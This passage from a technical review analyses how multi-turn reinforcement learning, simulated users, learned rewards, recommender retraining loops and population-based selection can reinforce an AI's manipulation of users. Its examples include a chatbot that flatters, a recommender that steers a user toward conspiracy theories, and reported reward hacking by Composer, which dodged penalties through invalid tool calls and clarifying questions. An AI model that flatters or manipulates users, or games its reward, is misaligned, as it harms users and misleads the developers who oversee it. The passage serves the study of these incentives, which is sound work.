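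They also tested a discounted maximum, which credits an attempt with the largest of its own score and the discounted later scores. With a factor of 0.8, the maximum did better than the sum over a few attempts. The sum with a factor of 0.4 did worse on the first attempt but better over eight. Under the maximum, the flattering chatbot would need a discount factor above 2/3, because one later rating of 1.5 would have to exceed the immediate 1.0 by itself after discounting.

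The researchers trained the final model on four attempts per task and tested it on eight. They ran 16 separate series of attempts for each task and kept the best program. This model and one trained on single attempts both solved 82% of the tasks, but the multi-turn model's programs ran at 1.10 times the standard speed on average, compared with 0.85 for the single-turn model's. With only one attempt allowed, the single-turn model did slightly better. Crediting attempts for later results thus produced a model that does a little worse at first and much better later. The developers wanted this in a programming model, but flattery also earns less reward at first and more later.

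#### Discounting between turns

Ding and colleagues combined group comparison with credit for individual turns. Their models solve mathematics problems in up to three turns and can write and run code in between. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong one can earn up to 0.5 if its code resembles the code from correct attempts. A formatting error subtracts 0.1 from the reward for the turn in which it occurs. The algorithm credits each turn with its discounted reward-to-go and compares all turns from all attempts with one another. With their discount factor of 0.9, the first of three turns still gets 81% of the final reward.

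The complete method averaged 51.26% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.78% for GRPO. Smaller tests on two of the benchmarks suggest that discounting contributed little by itself:

| Training method | Average on two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.86% |
| Separate rewards for each turn, no discounting | 46.18% |
| The same with $\gamma = 0.9$ | 45.29% |
| The same with $\gamma = 0.9$ and partial credit for wrong answers | 46.86% |

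Adding the discount factor lowered the average score, which rose again only with partial credit. In a separate comparison of discount factors, 0.5 and 0.7 did worse than 0.9 and 1. The scores for $\gamma = 1$ are identical to those of the run without partial credit, so this comparison may not isolate the discount factor either.

#### Credit for progress

Tao and colleagues measure their search agents' progress with a fixed copy of the original model. After each tool call, the copy estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The one-step credit for the next call is

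$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the remaining gap earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether the gap was large or small. Over a whole search of $T$ calls, the credits sum to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $d_0$ is the gap at the start and $d_T$ is the gap at the end. The total depends only on these two gaps, so the agent can't increase it with useless extra calls. The three-turn look-ahead accounts for searches that return only a list of links, where the evidence appears when the agent opens one.

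They added this credit to the usual GRPO advantage at a weight of 0.2. The average score over four search benchmarks rose from 29.5% to 34.0% for a small model and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a larger one. On the benchmark they used for comparisons, the small model scored 32.4% when the credit was the raw change in log-probability and 35.5% when it was the logarithmic ratio.

The correct answer is fixed, so the agent can't earn credit for progress by changing it. But the agent can influence a user's approval. If a developer used the same method to estimate the chance of a high final rating, the agent would get credit for flattery as soon as the flattery raised that chance.

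### Training against simulated users

In mathematics and web search, the environment returns program output or documents. When the environment is a user, the responses include approval, objections and changes of mind. Real people are too slow and expensive for most training runs, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the user. A simulated user also suits GRPO because it can start the same conversation many times with no memory of earlier attempts.

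In the notation of Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, the two models take turns:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

The agent $\pi$ writes a reply $y_t$ to the conversation so far, $H_t$. The simulator $u$ then writes the user's next message, which depends on that reply and on the task $c$. Training programs usually exclude the user's words from the update so that the agent doesn't learn to write them. The agent can still learn to elicit them, because the conversation's score depends on what the user does.

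#### When a change of attitude is the reward

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight training environments with simulated users, including travel booking, guessing games and customer service. In one, PersuadeGym, the agent argues against a claim the user holds and completes the task when the user's attitude changes. The incentive to influence the user comes from this goal, which the designers chose, but the horizon still determines which kinds of persuasion training can reinforce. Own-turn reward credits an argument only for a change in the same turn, while reward-to-go can credit a harmless opening question for a change of mind several turns later.

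Qian and colleagues compared several such schemes. When they credited each turn only with its own unchanged reward, training quickly collapsed because too few turns received any reward. They also tried giving all turns equal credit, using discounted reward-to-go, and rescaling the rewards so that small progress counted for more. How they divided credit among turns mattered less than how they scored the whole conversation. The collapse shows that own-turn credit can fail when most turns bring no reward, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot whose users rate every reply.

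#### Crediting only the next reaction

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as evidence about what the agent has just done. The user simulator privately labels its own behavior in each message. Confirming something, ending the conversation or supplying information that the agent asked for counts as +1, a vague answer as 0, and a request for clarification, an objection or a change of goal as −1. The algorithm compares these reactions across attempts at the same point in the conversation and credits each one only to the agent's actions since the previous user message. It doesn't pass later reactions back to earlier replies.

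If this were the only reward, training would be myopic across turns. But Zhao and colleagues add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$A_{k,q} = A_k^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{k,q}^{\text{reaction}}$$

Here $k$ is the attempt and $q$ is the stretch of conversation between two user messages. The first term is the same for every reply and depends on whether the agent completed the task, which the program checks against the final state of a database. The user's third message can therefore reinforce the first reply by helping to complete the task, for example by approving a change to a booking, but not by being friendly.

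With $\lambda = 0.5$, average success in nine customer-service settings rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one, averaged over three training runs each. The largest gains came in telephone support, where users carry out some of the steps on their own devices and report what happened. A series of single runs with the smaller model tested whether the timing and content of the reactions mattered:

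| Reaction credit | Weight $\lambda$ | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.7% |
| Correctly matched | 0.1 | 36.8% |
| Correctly matched | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| Shifted by one stretch of conversation | 0.5 | 33.9% |
| Randomly positive or negative | 0.5 | 32.7% |

Moving the reactions by one stretch removed the whole benefit. In these tasks, at least, a user's reaction gave useful information about what the agent had just done, and immediate credit was enough to learn from it.

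Adding immediate credit doesn't necessarily cancel a long-term incentive, though. Suppose a developer applied this formula to the flattering chatbot, with each turn's rating as the reaction and the last rating as the outcome. If half the conversations in a group begin with flattery, a flattering first reply gets −1 for the reaction and +1 for the outcome. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its advantage is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while the plain answer's is −0.5. Training would favour the plain answer only if $\lambda$ were above 1. Zhao and colleagues keep $\lambda$ at or below 0.5, partly because they worry that an agent could learn to exploit the simulator's reactions.

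Over one training run, the share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83%. The agent may have given better service, or it may have learned what makes this simulator react positively. The share alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

#### Comparing replies in the same situation

GRPO gives a turn that asks for a missing date the same credit as one that repeats a failed search in the same conversation. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such turns in booking and retail tasks. Before each action, their agent writes a note, hidden from the user, about what the task requires, what information is missing and what it has already tried. The algorithm groups turns from different conversations when their notes describe the same situation, then compares the discounted results within each group. Each result is $\gamma^{T-t}R$, where $R$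 is the reward at the end of the task and $T - t$ is the number of turns remaining. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this favours replies that reach success sooner. The algorithm adds the result of the comparison to the usual advantage for the whole conversation.

The researchers made the simulated user harder to serve by hiding 40% of its sentences from the agent. On one booking benchmark, the new method raised a small model's success rate with these users from 72.0% to 76.8%.

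Comparing replies in the same situation removes much of the effect of what happened earlier, but it doesn't make training myopic. The myopic algorithm Carlsmith describes also compares actions in one situation, but it uses only that day's reward, while Bao and colleagues use the final result. With ordinary users of the flattering chatbot, their comparison would still favour flattery if the final rating decided success. The notes also record the task but not the user's mood, so their algorithm could group a won-over user with an ordinary one. A plain reply to the won-over user would then get credit for earlier flattery.

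#### Ratings from the simulated user

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained a simulator that rates each reply from 1 to 5 before writing the user's next message. Most earlier projects that trained assistants against simulators, including CollabLLM and UserRL, took their reward from elsewhere, such as a separate model acting as judge. The researchers built the simulator from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, to which a larger model had added estimates of what each user was thinking and how satisfied they were.

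They then used GRPO to train a small assistant to maximise the average rating over conversations of three turns. Every reply has its own rating, but GRPO's usual rule credits all three replies for the average, so the user's third rating can reinforce the first reply. In the running example, the average is 1.2 for the conversation that begins with flattery and 1.0 for the plain one. A developer could make the same setup myopic without collecting new data by using own-turn credit, which credits each rating only to its own reply.

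The share of task requirements that the assistant met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a separate judge gave almost the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice as much computation. In the test, the assistant gave one response to each task, which was scored against a checklist. The results therefore show that the assistant became more useful, but not whether it also learned to raise its later ratings.

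The simulator is instructed to judge replies only by what an ordinary user could notice, such as the format or a missing part of the answer, and not by facts the user couldn't check. This is realistic, but a convincing error can therefore earn a good rating. When the simulator used in training rated conversations that real people had also rated, its scores had a correlation of 0.38 with theirs.

#### Coaching from the next message

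Phan and colleagues trained their simulator partly on people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They then froze the simulator and used GRPO to train an agent on task reward. A late user message can therefore reinforce the agent's earlier replies if it affects the agent's success.

They also added a second training signal with a much shorter horizon. A coaching model is given the conversation up to a reply, the reply itself, the private thoughts the simulator generated about it and the user's next message. It then writes a short note about how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent re-scores the reply with this note in its context, and training gives more weight to the words that the note makes more likely. The note contains nothing from later turns, so this signal credits a reply only for the user's immediate response.

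Phan and colleagues tested the agents with nine simulators that had not been used in training. Agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user scored 26.1 on average, those trained with the new simulator scored 29.5, and coaching raised this to 31.1. Both improvements appeared with all nine simulators, so it is less likely that the agents had just learned the quirks of one simulated user, though every user in the test was still a language model.

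Simulated users can differ greatly from real ones. On one customer-service benchmark, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. Its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user, because such models tend to be more cooperative and explicit than people. Two smaller models without special training lowered the rate by about 15 points. An agent trained against a simulator learns how that simulator responds to influence. If the simulated user always gives honest ratings, flattery gains nothing, and training doesn't reveal the incentive to flatter. Training reinforces flattery more than real users would if the simulated user is too easily won over. A more realistic simulator makes training more useful, but where real people respond to flattery, the simulated users' later approval can also reinforce it.

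## Rewards that already contain the future

A discount factor of zero limits training to the present reward, but the agent still learns to pursue later results if that reward reflects them. For example, a developer may reward each recommendation with the watch time of the whole session, or each reply with someone's forecast of its consequences. Rewarding the flattering chatbot's first reply with the total of all remaining ratings is enough to include the later gains that own-turn credit left out.

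### Session totals and repeated retraining

Carroll and colleagues examine a common design for recommender systems. A model predicts a long-term metric, such as watch time over the session, for each item the system could show. If $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the prediction for item $a$ and a user in context $s$, the system shows the item with the highest prediction:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

YouTube was optimising session watch time myopically in 2016. Nothing in the formula adds up later rewards or plans a sequence of videos. But the company also retrains the model regularly, in a loop:

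1. Deploy the system with the current predictor.
2. Record what it shows and the long-term metric that follows.
3. Continue training the predictor on these records.
4. Return to the first step.

Carroll and colleagues point out that this loop amounts to policy iteration, a standard way of solving long-horizon problems. The watch time after a video depends on what the system shows next, so an accurate predictor learns $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total to expect from showing $a$ now and following the current policy $\pi$ afterwards. Let $\pi'$ be the new policy, which picks the item with the highest $Q^\pi$. Then

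$$V^\pi(s) \le Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + V^\pi(s')\,] \le \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + Q^\pi(s',\pi'(s'))\,] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s)$$

The first step holds because the best item is at least as good as the old policy's choice. Each later step applies the same reasoning one turn later, until the new policy makes every choice. Retraining therefore never lowers the expected total. With exact predictions and finitely many policies, the loop stops only when no choice can be improved, and the policy is then optimal for the whole session.

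### Two rounds of retraining with Bob

In the conspiracy-theory example, the loop can find influence that a single round would miss. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 for being left alone and −100 for conspiracy theories. Once influenced, he gives −100 for being left alone and 100 for conspiracy theories.

Take sessions of five turns and a system that leaves Bob alone except for very rare random recommendations. The predictor learns the following totals for the first turn:

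| Source of the training data | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 50 | −170 |
| System after one retraining | 50 | 300 |

In the original data, a random conspiracy theory earns −100. The system then leaves the influenced Bob alone, which earns another −100, and the last three turns earn 10 each. The retrained system therefore still leaves him alone in the first turn. But in the same data, once Bob is influenced, another conspiracy theory leads to a total of 20 over the remaining four turns, compared with −70 for leaving him alone.

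After one retraining, the system keeps Bob influenced if he has already been influenced by chance. The next batch of data therefore contains sessions in which a rating of −100 is followed by four ratings of 100. After the second retraining, the system starts showing him conspiracy theories on purpose. The metric and the discount factor have not changed, and each prediction was accurate for the system that produced the data.

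Flattery needs only one round because a plain answer afterward is enough to get the later gains. In three-turn conversations, a predictor of total ratings learns to predict 3.6 for a flattering opening and 3.0 for a plain one, even when it learns from a chatbot that rarely flatters.

The argument depends on low prediction error, including for items that the system rarely shows. If the original recommender never shows a conspiracy theory, the predictor has to extrapolate the effect of showing one from other items. Carroll and colleagues add that long-term outcomes are hard to predict accurately, that users and content change between rounds, and that real recommenders filter and reorder items to add variety. They leave open how much these complications weaken the recommender's ability to influence users. Still, they suggest treating the longest horizon in the metric as the system's effective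 horizon. By that rule, a one-step recommender trained on session watch time has a horizon of one session, and one trained on whether people return next week has a horizon of at least a week. Selecting whole models by retention can lengthen the horizon in a similar way.

### Means that a reward model treats as ends

A reward learned from people's choices can also reflect future outcomes that nobody measured, because people think ahead when they choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns from her choice needs to distinguish these motives, because if she is choosing for her health, it could help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

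Their model of human choice compares two short stretches of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$. A person scores each stretch by adding up its rewards and the value of the state in which it ends. If $h$ runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, its score is

$$B(h) = r(s_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V_*(s_T)$$

Here $V_*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The person chooses $h$ over $h'$ with probability $\sigma(B(h) - B(h'))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The usual method of reward learning leaves out $V_*$ and assumes that choices depend only on the rewards.

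Marklund and colleagues prove that when the usual method learns from choices between single steps that begin in the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given enough data linking all the states. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The method attributes the difference between those values to reward. Choices between longer sequences of steps produce a mixture of reward and value.

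They use a three-state example to show how damaging this can be. An agent starts in a common state with reward 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, always moving on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 because it is one step from the goal, which has a value of 19.8. An agent that treats these values as rewards can collect 18.6 at every step by staying in the intermediate state. Going round the circuit would earn it less than 0.4 per step, because it would spend nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. It therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its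 true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

Mixing a small share of value into the learned reward causes a similar failure. If the learned reward is 90% true reward and 10% value, the intermediate state gets about 0.96, and staying there still beats the 0.2 from going round. The general theorem shows that for any fixed minimum share of value, the agent gets stuck once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

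Something similar happened to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder because its learned reward was high there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward model learns from experts' choices to assign high reward to the early exercises, in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The AI can keep earning reward by repeating those exercises, whereas a cured patient leaves. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example and that real learned rewards won't follow their exact definition of a mixture.

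### Counting the future once or twice

The agent in the three-state example gets stuck because it maximises a long-run average of scores that already include the future. A myopic agent with the same scores correctly moves on from the intermediate state, because moving on scores 19.8 and staying scores 18.6. Setting $\gamma = 0$ avoids counting the future twice, but the agent then behaves optimally over the long run, so it isn't myopic in the sense that protects users.

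Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, make a related point about chatbots. They assume that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best available one, given that the best policy follows. The negative of that shortfall is the *optimal advantage* $A_*$. A program that tries to learn a reward from such judgments learns $A_*$ instead. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less, so the best achievable total from any state is also 0. Later states therefore add nothing to the comparison between two present actions, and the optimal policy is the same for every discount factor. An agent rewarded with $A_*$ has no reason to linger in a promising state, as it would if it were rewarded with plain value.

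Knox and colleagues apply this to ChatGPT and other assistants that hold multi-turn conversations but learn from comparisons of single replies. Under the usual interpretation, their developers learn a reward and then maximise it with $\gamma = 0$, a choice Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If people's judgments instead reflect the optimal advantage, the same code and update train the assistant to choose the best reply for the whole conversation.

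In the flattering chatbot example, evaluators might compare replies by how much they help to maximise discounted ratings over an endless conversation at $\gamma = 0.9$. With an ordinary user, flattery has an optimal advantage of 0 and a plain answer has −0.41. Training at $\gamma = 0$ reinforces flattery if it uses these judgments, but discourages it if it uses the user's rating for that turn.

Evaluators who care about the user's interests could have the opposite effect. If they expect flattery to leave the user worse informed, they may mark it down even when the user would enjoy it. The effect depends on whose expectations the reward contains and what that person is trying to achieve. When the reward is a forecast rather than a measured session total, the user's actual later ratings never enter the update, unless developers compute the evaluator's approval from later outcomes.

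The argument about advantages holds exactly only if the learned scores are correct. Knox and colleagues tested the effect of errors in small grid worlds with artificial preferences. If errors give some loop of actions a positive total, an agent trained over many steps prefers to repeat the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent prefers to finish as soon as possible. Treating the learned scores as rewards, instead of choosing the highest-scoring action, changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those changes followed this pattern. In a chatbot trained over whole conversations, the first kind of error would reward keeping the user talking, whatever the evaluators had wanted. With $\gamma = 0$, the error has no such effect.

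### The user's next message as a reward

Some recent systems base the reward for a reply on what the user says next. This gives developers a large supply of feedback without asking anyone for a rating.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, trained an agent to work out what a non-expert wants from a new website. It breaks the project into topics and asks multiple-choice questions about each. Users can answer "DontCare" if a question is outside their concern. For a sequence $S$ of questions on one topic, the reward is

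$$\text{UR}(S) = -\frac{\text{number of DontCare answers}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

The agent gets no credit for later topics, but the questions within a topic share one reward, so the horizon is slightly longer than a single turn.

A language model played the users, who each had a hidden list of requirements. Rewards from users' reactions alone raised the share of requirements that the final document met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards from an expert evaluator, who compared the results with the hidden list, raised it to 55.9%. The gain from users' reactions came from the two parts of the document on which the agent had trained. The average over the other three parts fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, but those parts improved slightly when the researchers used GPT-5 to plan the topics and write the document.

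The penalty doesn't apply when a user answers "DontKnow", the response for questions they don't understand, so an agent could also avoid the penalty by asking harder questions. Each simulated user had a fixed list of requirements, so the agent couldn't earn reward by persuading users to care about something new, though it might with real people.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal assistant while people use it. After each user message, a second model scores the assistant's previous reply as +1, 0 or −1 by majority vote. A repeated request counts as dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, the second model also turns it into a short hint, and training moves the assistant towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint.

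The researchers tested this with a simulated student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The first message of each session never mentioned the preference. When one assistant was trained on all three users with both scores and hints, it took an average of 10.3 sessions before its first replies met the preference three times in a row. Scores alone took 14.1 sessions, and hints alone took 29.7. So rewarding only the reaction in the next message changed how the assistant opened later sessions, though the program detected the preferences by simple signs such as bold text, reply length or the phrase "well done!"

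Live products use such signals too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison with live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and a measure of whether the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%.

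Whether an edit survives is a longer-term measure than the user's next message. If a developer rewarded surviving edits and kept retraining on the results, the loop would resemble the one Carroll and colleagues analyse, with a new round every few hours. Cursor's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but the company expects agents to work for longer before anyone checks them. It plans to learn from users' judgments of the complete results, though this feedback will be less frequent.

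### What pays within a single turn

Under next-message reward, the user reads the reply before giving the feedback used to score it. So even with $\gamma = 0$, the system can get more reward by changing the user, as long as the change takes effect before the next message.

Suppose an answer contains an error with probability $q$, and the user notices it with probability $d$. A complaint gives a reward of −1 and any other reaction gives +1. The expected reward is then

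$$1 - 2qd$$

With $q = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, this is 0.8. Halving either the number of errors or the chance that each is noticed raises it to 0.9. A higher reward therefore doesn't show whether answers became more accurate or their confident tone stopped the user from checking. Training will favour whichever change arises first or is easier to learn.

| Effect of a reply on the user | Reinforced by the next message at $\gamma = 0$? |
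|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Yes, if the user recognises it |
| Makes an error harder to notice | Yes |
| Lowers what the user asks for, straight away | Yes, if it prevents a complaint |
| Wins the user over at an immediate cost, as flattery does here | No |
| Builds dependence that shows only after many turns | No |

One-turn training thus still blocks influence that needs an initial sacrifice, but not influence that works immediately. With a wider reward window, more effects count toward the reward. For example, if the judge scored the next three messages together, opening with flattery would again earn more reward than a plain answer.

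The rules for turning messages into scores also give a model ways to avoid penalties. At first, Jackson and colleagues discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the negative reward. The team fixed the problem by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits dropped until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

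Neither case shows that Composer changed what users wanted. But a question does change what the user will say next, and some training methods reward that directly. The method of Zhao and colleagues gives +1 when a user supplies information the agent asked for. A model could earn that by asking an easy question whose answer it doesn't need. Scoring only replies that get another message can cause a similar problem, because it penalises a bad reply when the user complains but not when the user leaves without a word.

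### The case for asking later

Users often react to advice before they know whether it was good, a problem that a longer view can correct. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate feedback rewards a system for raising people's expectations. A shopper who wants an 8K television may be pleased to hear that a set has 8K resolution and find out only after buying it that it doesn't.

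They distinguish two ways of valuing an interaction. The *foresight value* is the benefit a person expects, given beliefs that the AI's reply may have distorted. The *hindsight value* averages over outcomes from a world model, a separate simulation of what would happen next. The simulation doesn't use the conversation as evidence about the product, so a false claim about the television can't make the simulated one better. They show evaluators the simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

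The team trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the shopper's requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase it was up to 1, depending on how the price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option. In one experiment with simulated shoppers, training on immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training with some hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes.

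A study with 200 people found a similar difference. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterwards:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

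The two chatbots received nearly the same first rating, although one led people to make much worse purchases. This is good evidence against using immediate satisfaction as the only reward. It also shows a problem with a very short horizon, since the evidence that a claim is false appears after the turn in which the chatbot makes it.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's comparison closer to the full long-term one. If evaluators see outcomes for $N$ further steps, the part they miss can change the difference between two options by at most

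$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.09 after 44. These are worst cases, and in the shopping task a single fact about the product was enough to help.

But the proof takes the person's preferences as fixed. The shoppers in the experiments had a stated requirement, and no conversation could change whether a television met it. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. In their framework, a retrospective judgment can increase the system's incentive to influence people, as it does when Bob gives his rating after the system has changed him.

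Timing has the same effect on the flattering chatbot. An ordinary user asked straight after the first reply rates the plain answer higher. Suppose instead that the developer waits a turn before asking, and that users won over by flattery judge the first reply as generously as everything else. Flattery now gets 1.5 and the plain answer still gets 1.0, so training with $\gamma = 0$ reinforces flattery. Collecting ratings in hindsight removes the reward for misleading users about an outcome, but it can add a reward for changing the standards they judge it by. Liang and colleagues' simulated evaluators kept their original requirements. That is easier to arrange when users are judging a television's resolution than when they are judging advice about politics, health or how to live.

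## Outer training loops and correlations between episodes

If a developer sets the discount factor to zero, asks for each rating straight after the reply and keeps forecasts out of the reward, every update is myopic. But developers usually train several versions of a system and keep the best one, and they may compare the versions over days or weeks of use. Krueger and colleagues ran the first published experiments on whether such selection can reveal an incentive that myopic training had hidden.

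### Selecting whole learners

Researchers call the ordinary training of each system the *inner loop*, to distinguish it from the outer loop that selects among systems. Krueger and colleagues mostly used *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After every $T$ inner steps, it does three things:

1. It measures how well each learner performs.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
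3. It makes small random changes to every learner's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.

Population-based training gives the outer loop more control than most methods do. It copies the trained parameters as well as the hyperparameters, while an ordinary hyperparameter search copies only the hyperparameters. The outer loop can therefore select directly for a behaviour, and it does so many times in one run.

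### Two tests with a hidden incentive

In one deliberately simple test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first number at the next step. This raises the expected squared error at the current step by at least 0.25, but lowers it at the next step by the variance of the first number. The learner passes if it keeps predicting 0 and fails if it accepts the extra error to make its later task easier.

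The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. As with the flattering chatbot, a small loss is followed by a larger gain. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure here.

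The agent can't see its previous action, and its whole policy is a single probability $c$ of cooperating. Its expected reward at any step is

$$P(\text{previous action was to cooperate}) - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A myopic update treats the previous action as fixed, in which case reward falls as $c$ rises, so the update lowers $c$. The outer loop compares agents whose previous actions came from their own policies. For an agent whose policy has stayed the same, the first term is also $c$, and the expected reward becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which rises with $c$. The outer loop therefore favors higher $c$, even though it uses the same rewards as the myopic update and scores each agent only on the last step of the interval.

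Learners in both tests almost always passed without an outer loop, but often failed under population-based training with a large population. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation became common only with large populations and short intervals between outer-loop steps. A large population is more likely to contain a few agents that cooperate unusually often, which selection then spreads. With a short interval, the outer loop acts more often and the inner loop has less time to train the cooperation away.

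### Selection after every single step

An outer loop that compares agents every ten steps can favour cooperation because an agent collects the benefit of cooperating before the comparison. But population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step ($T = 1$).

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, because it cooperated at the previous step. The outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it also defected last time. The outer loop then copies one defector over the other, which changes nothing. If we continue with the same rules, both defectors earn −0.5 at the following step, so a cooperator becomes the best agent and replaces one of them. The remaining defector is replaced two steps later. Defection spreads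 to two agents and then disappears, even though it always increases an agent's reward at the step when the agent adopts it.

The explanation is that cooperation is correlated across steps, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is probably receiving the benefit. To separate this from the effect of a longer comparison, the researchers tested two algorithms that each had only one of the two features. The first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward of the last $T$ steps. It produced cooperation only when $T$ was above 1, as expected if the longer comparison was responsible.

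### Cooperation without an outer loop

The second was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. With $\gamma = 0$, this estimate is the average immediate reward the agent has received for that action. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise. Although there was no outer loop, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

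If both previous actions were equally likely, the averages of the columns in the reward table would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat itself. Random picks included, it takes its preferred action 95% of the time, so the average rewards depend on which action it currently prefers:

| Preferred action | Average reward when it defects | Average reward when it cooperates |
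|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Defect | −0.45 | −0.95 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows, but the algorithm pools data from the two. Most of the data on cooperating comes from the top row, and most of the data on defecting comes from the bottom row. If the agent has spent equal time in each row, its estimates are about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so it cooperates.

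While the agent cooperates, its rare random defections earn 0.45 on average and slowly raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, its defections start to earn −0.45, and the estimate drops again. The two estimates therefore stay close together. Ignoring the steps just after a switch, they are equal when the agent cooperates about 89% of the time, which fits the observed range.

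The failure occurred only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed its starting state as cooperative. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. Even with this setup, only 10 of the 30 runs in the full set failed. Failed runs showed no sign of recovering over 50,000 steps, though the researchers haven't proved that the behaviour lasts forever.

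The same error could affect a chatbot trained on pooled conversation logs. Suppose the logs contain ten-turn conversations, half from a version that always flatters and half from one that always answers plainly. The flattering replies average a rating of 1.41, because nine of every ten went to a user who was already won over. The plain replies average 1.0. A model that predicts immediate ratings without seeing the user's state would learn that flattery is better, although flattery never gets a higher immediate rating from a user in the same state. Conversation history helps prevent this, but only to the extent that it shows the user's state.

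### Moving learners between environments

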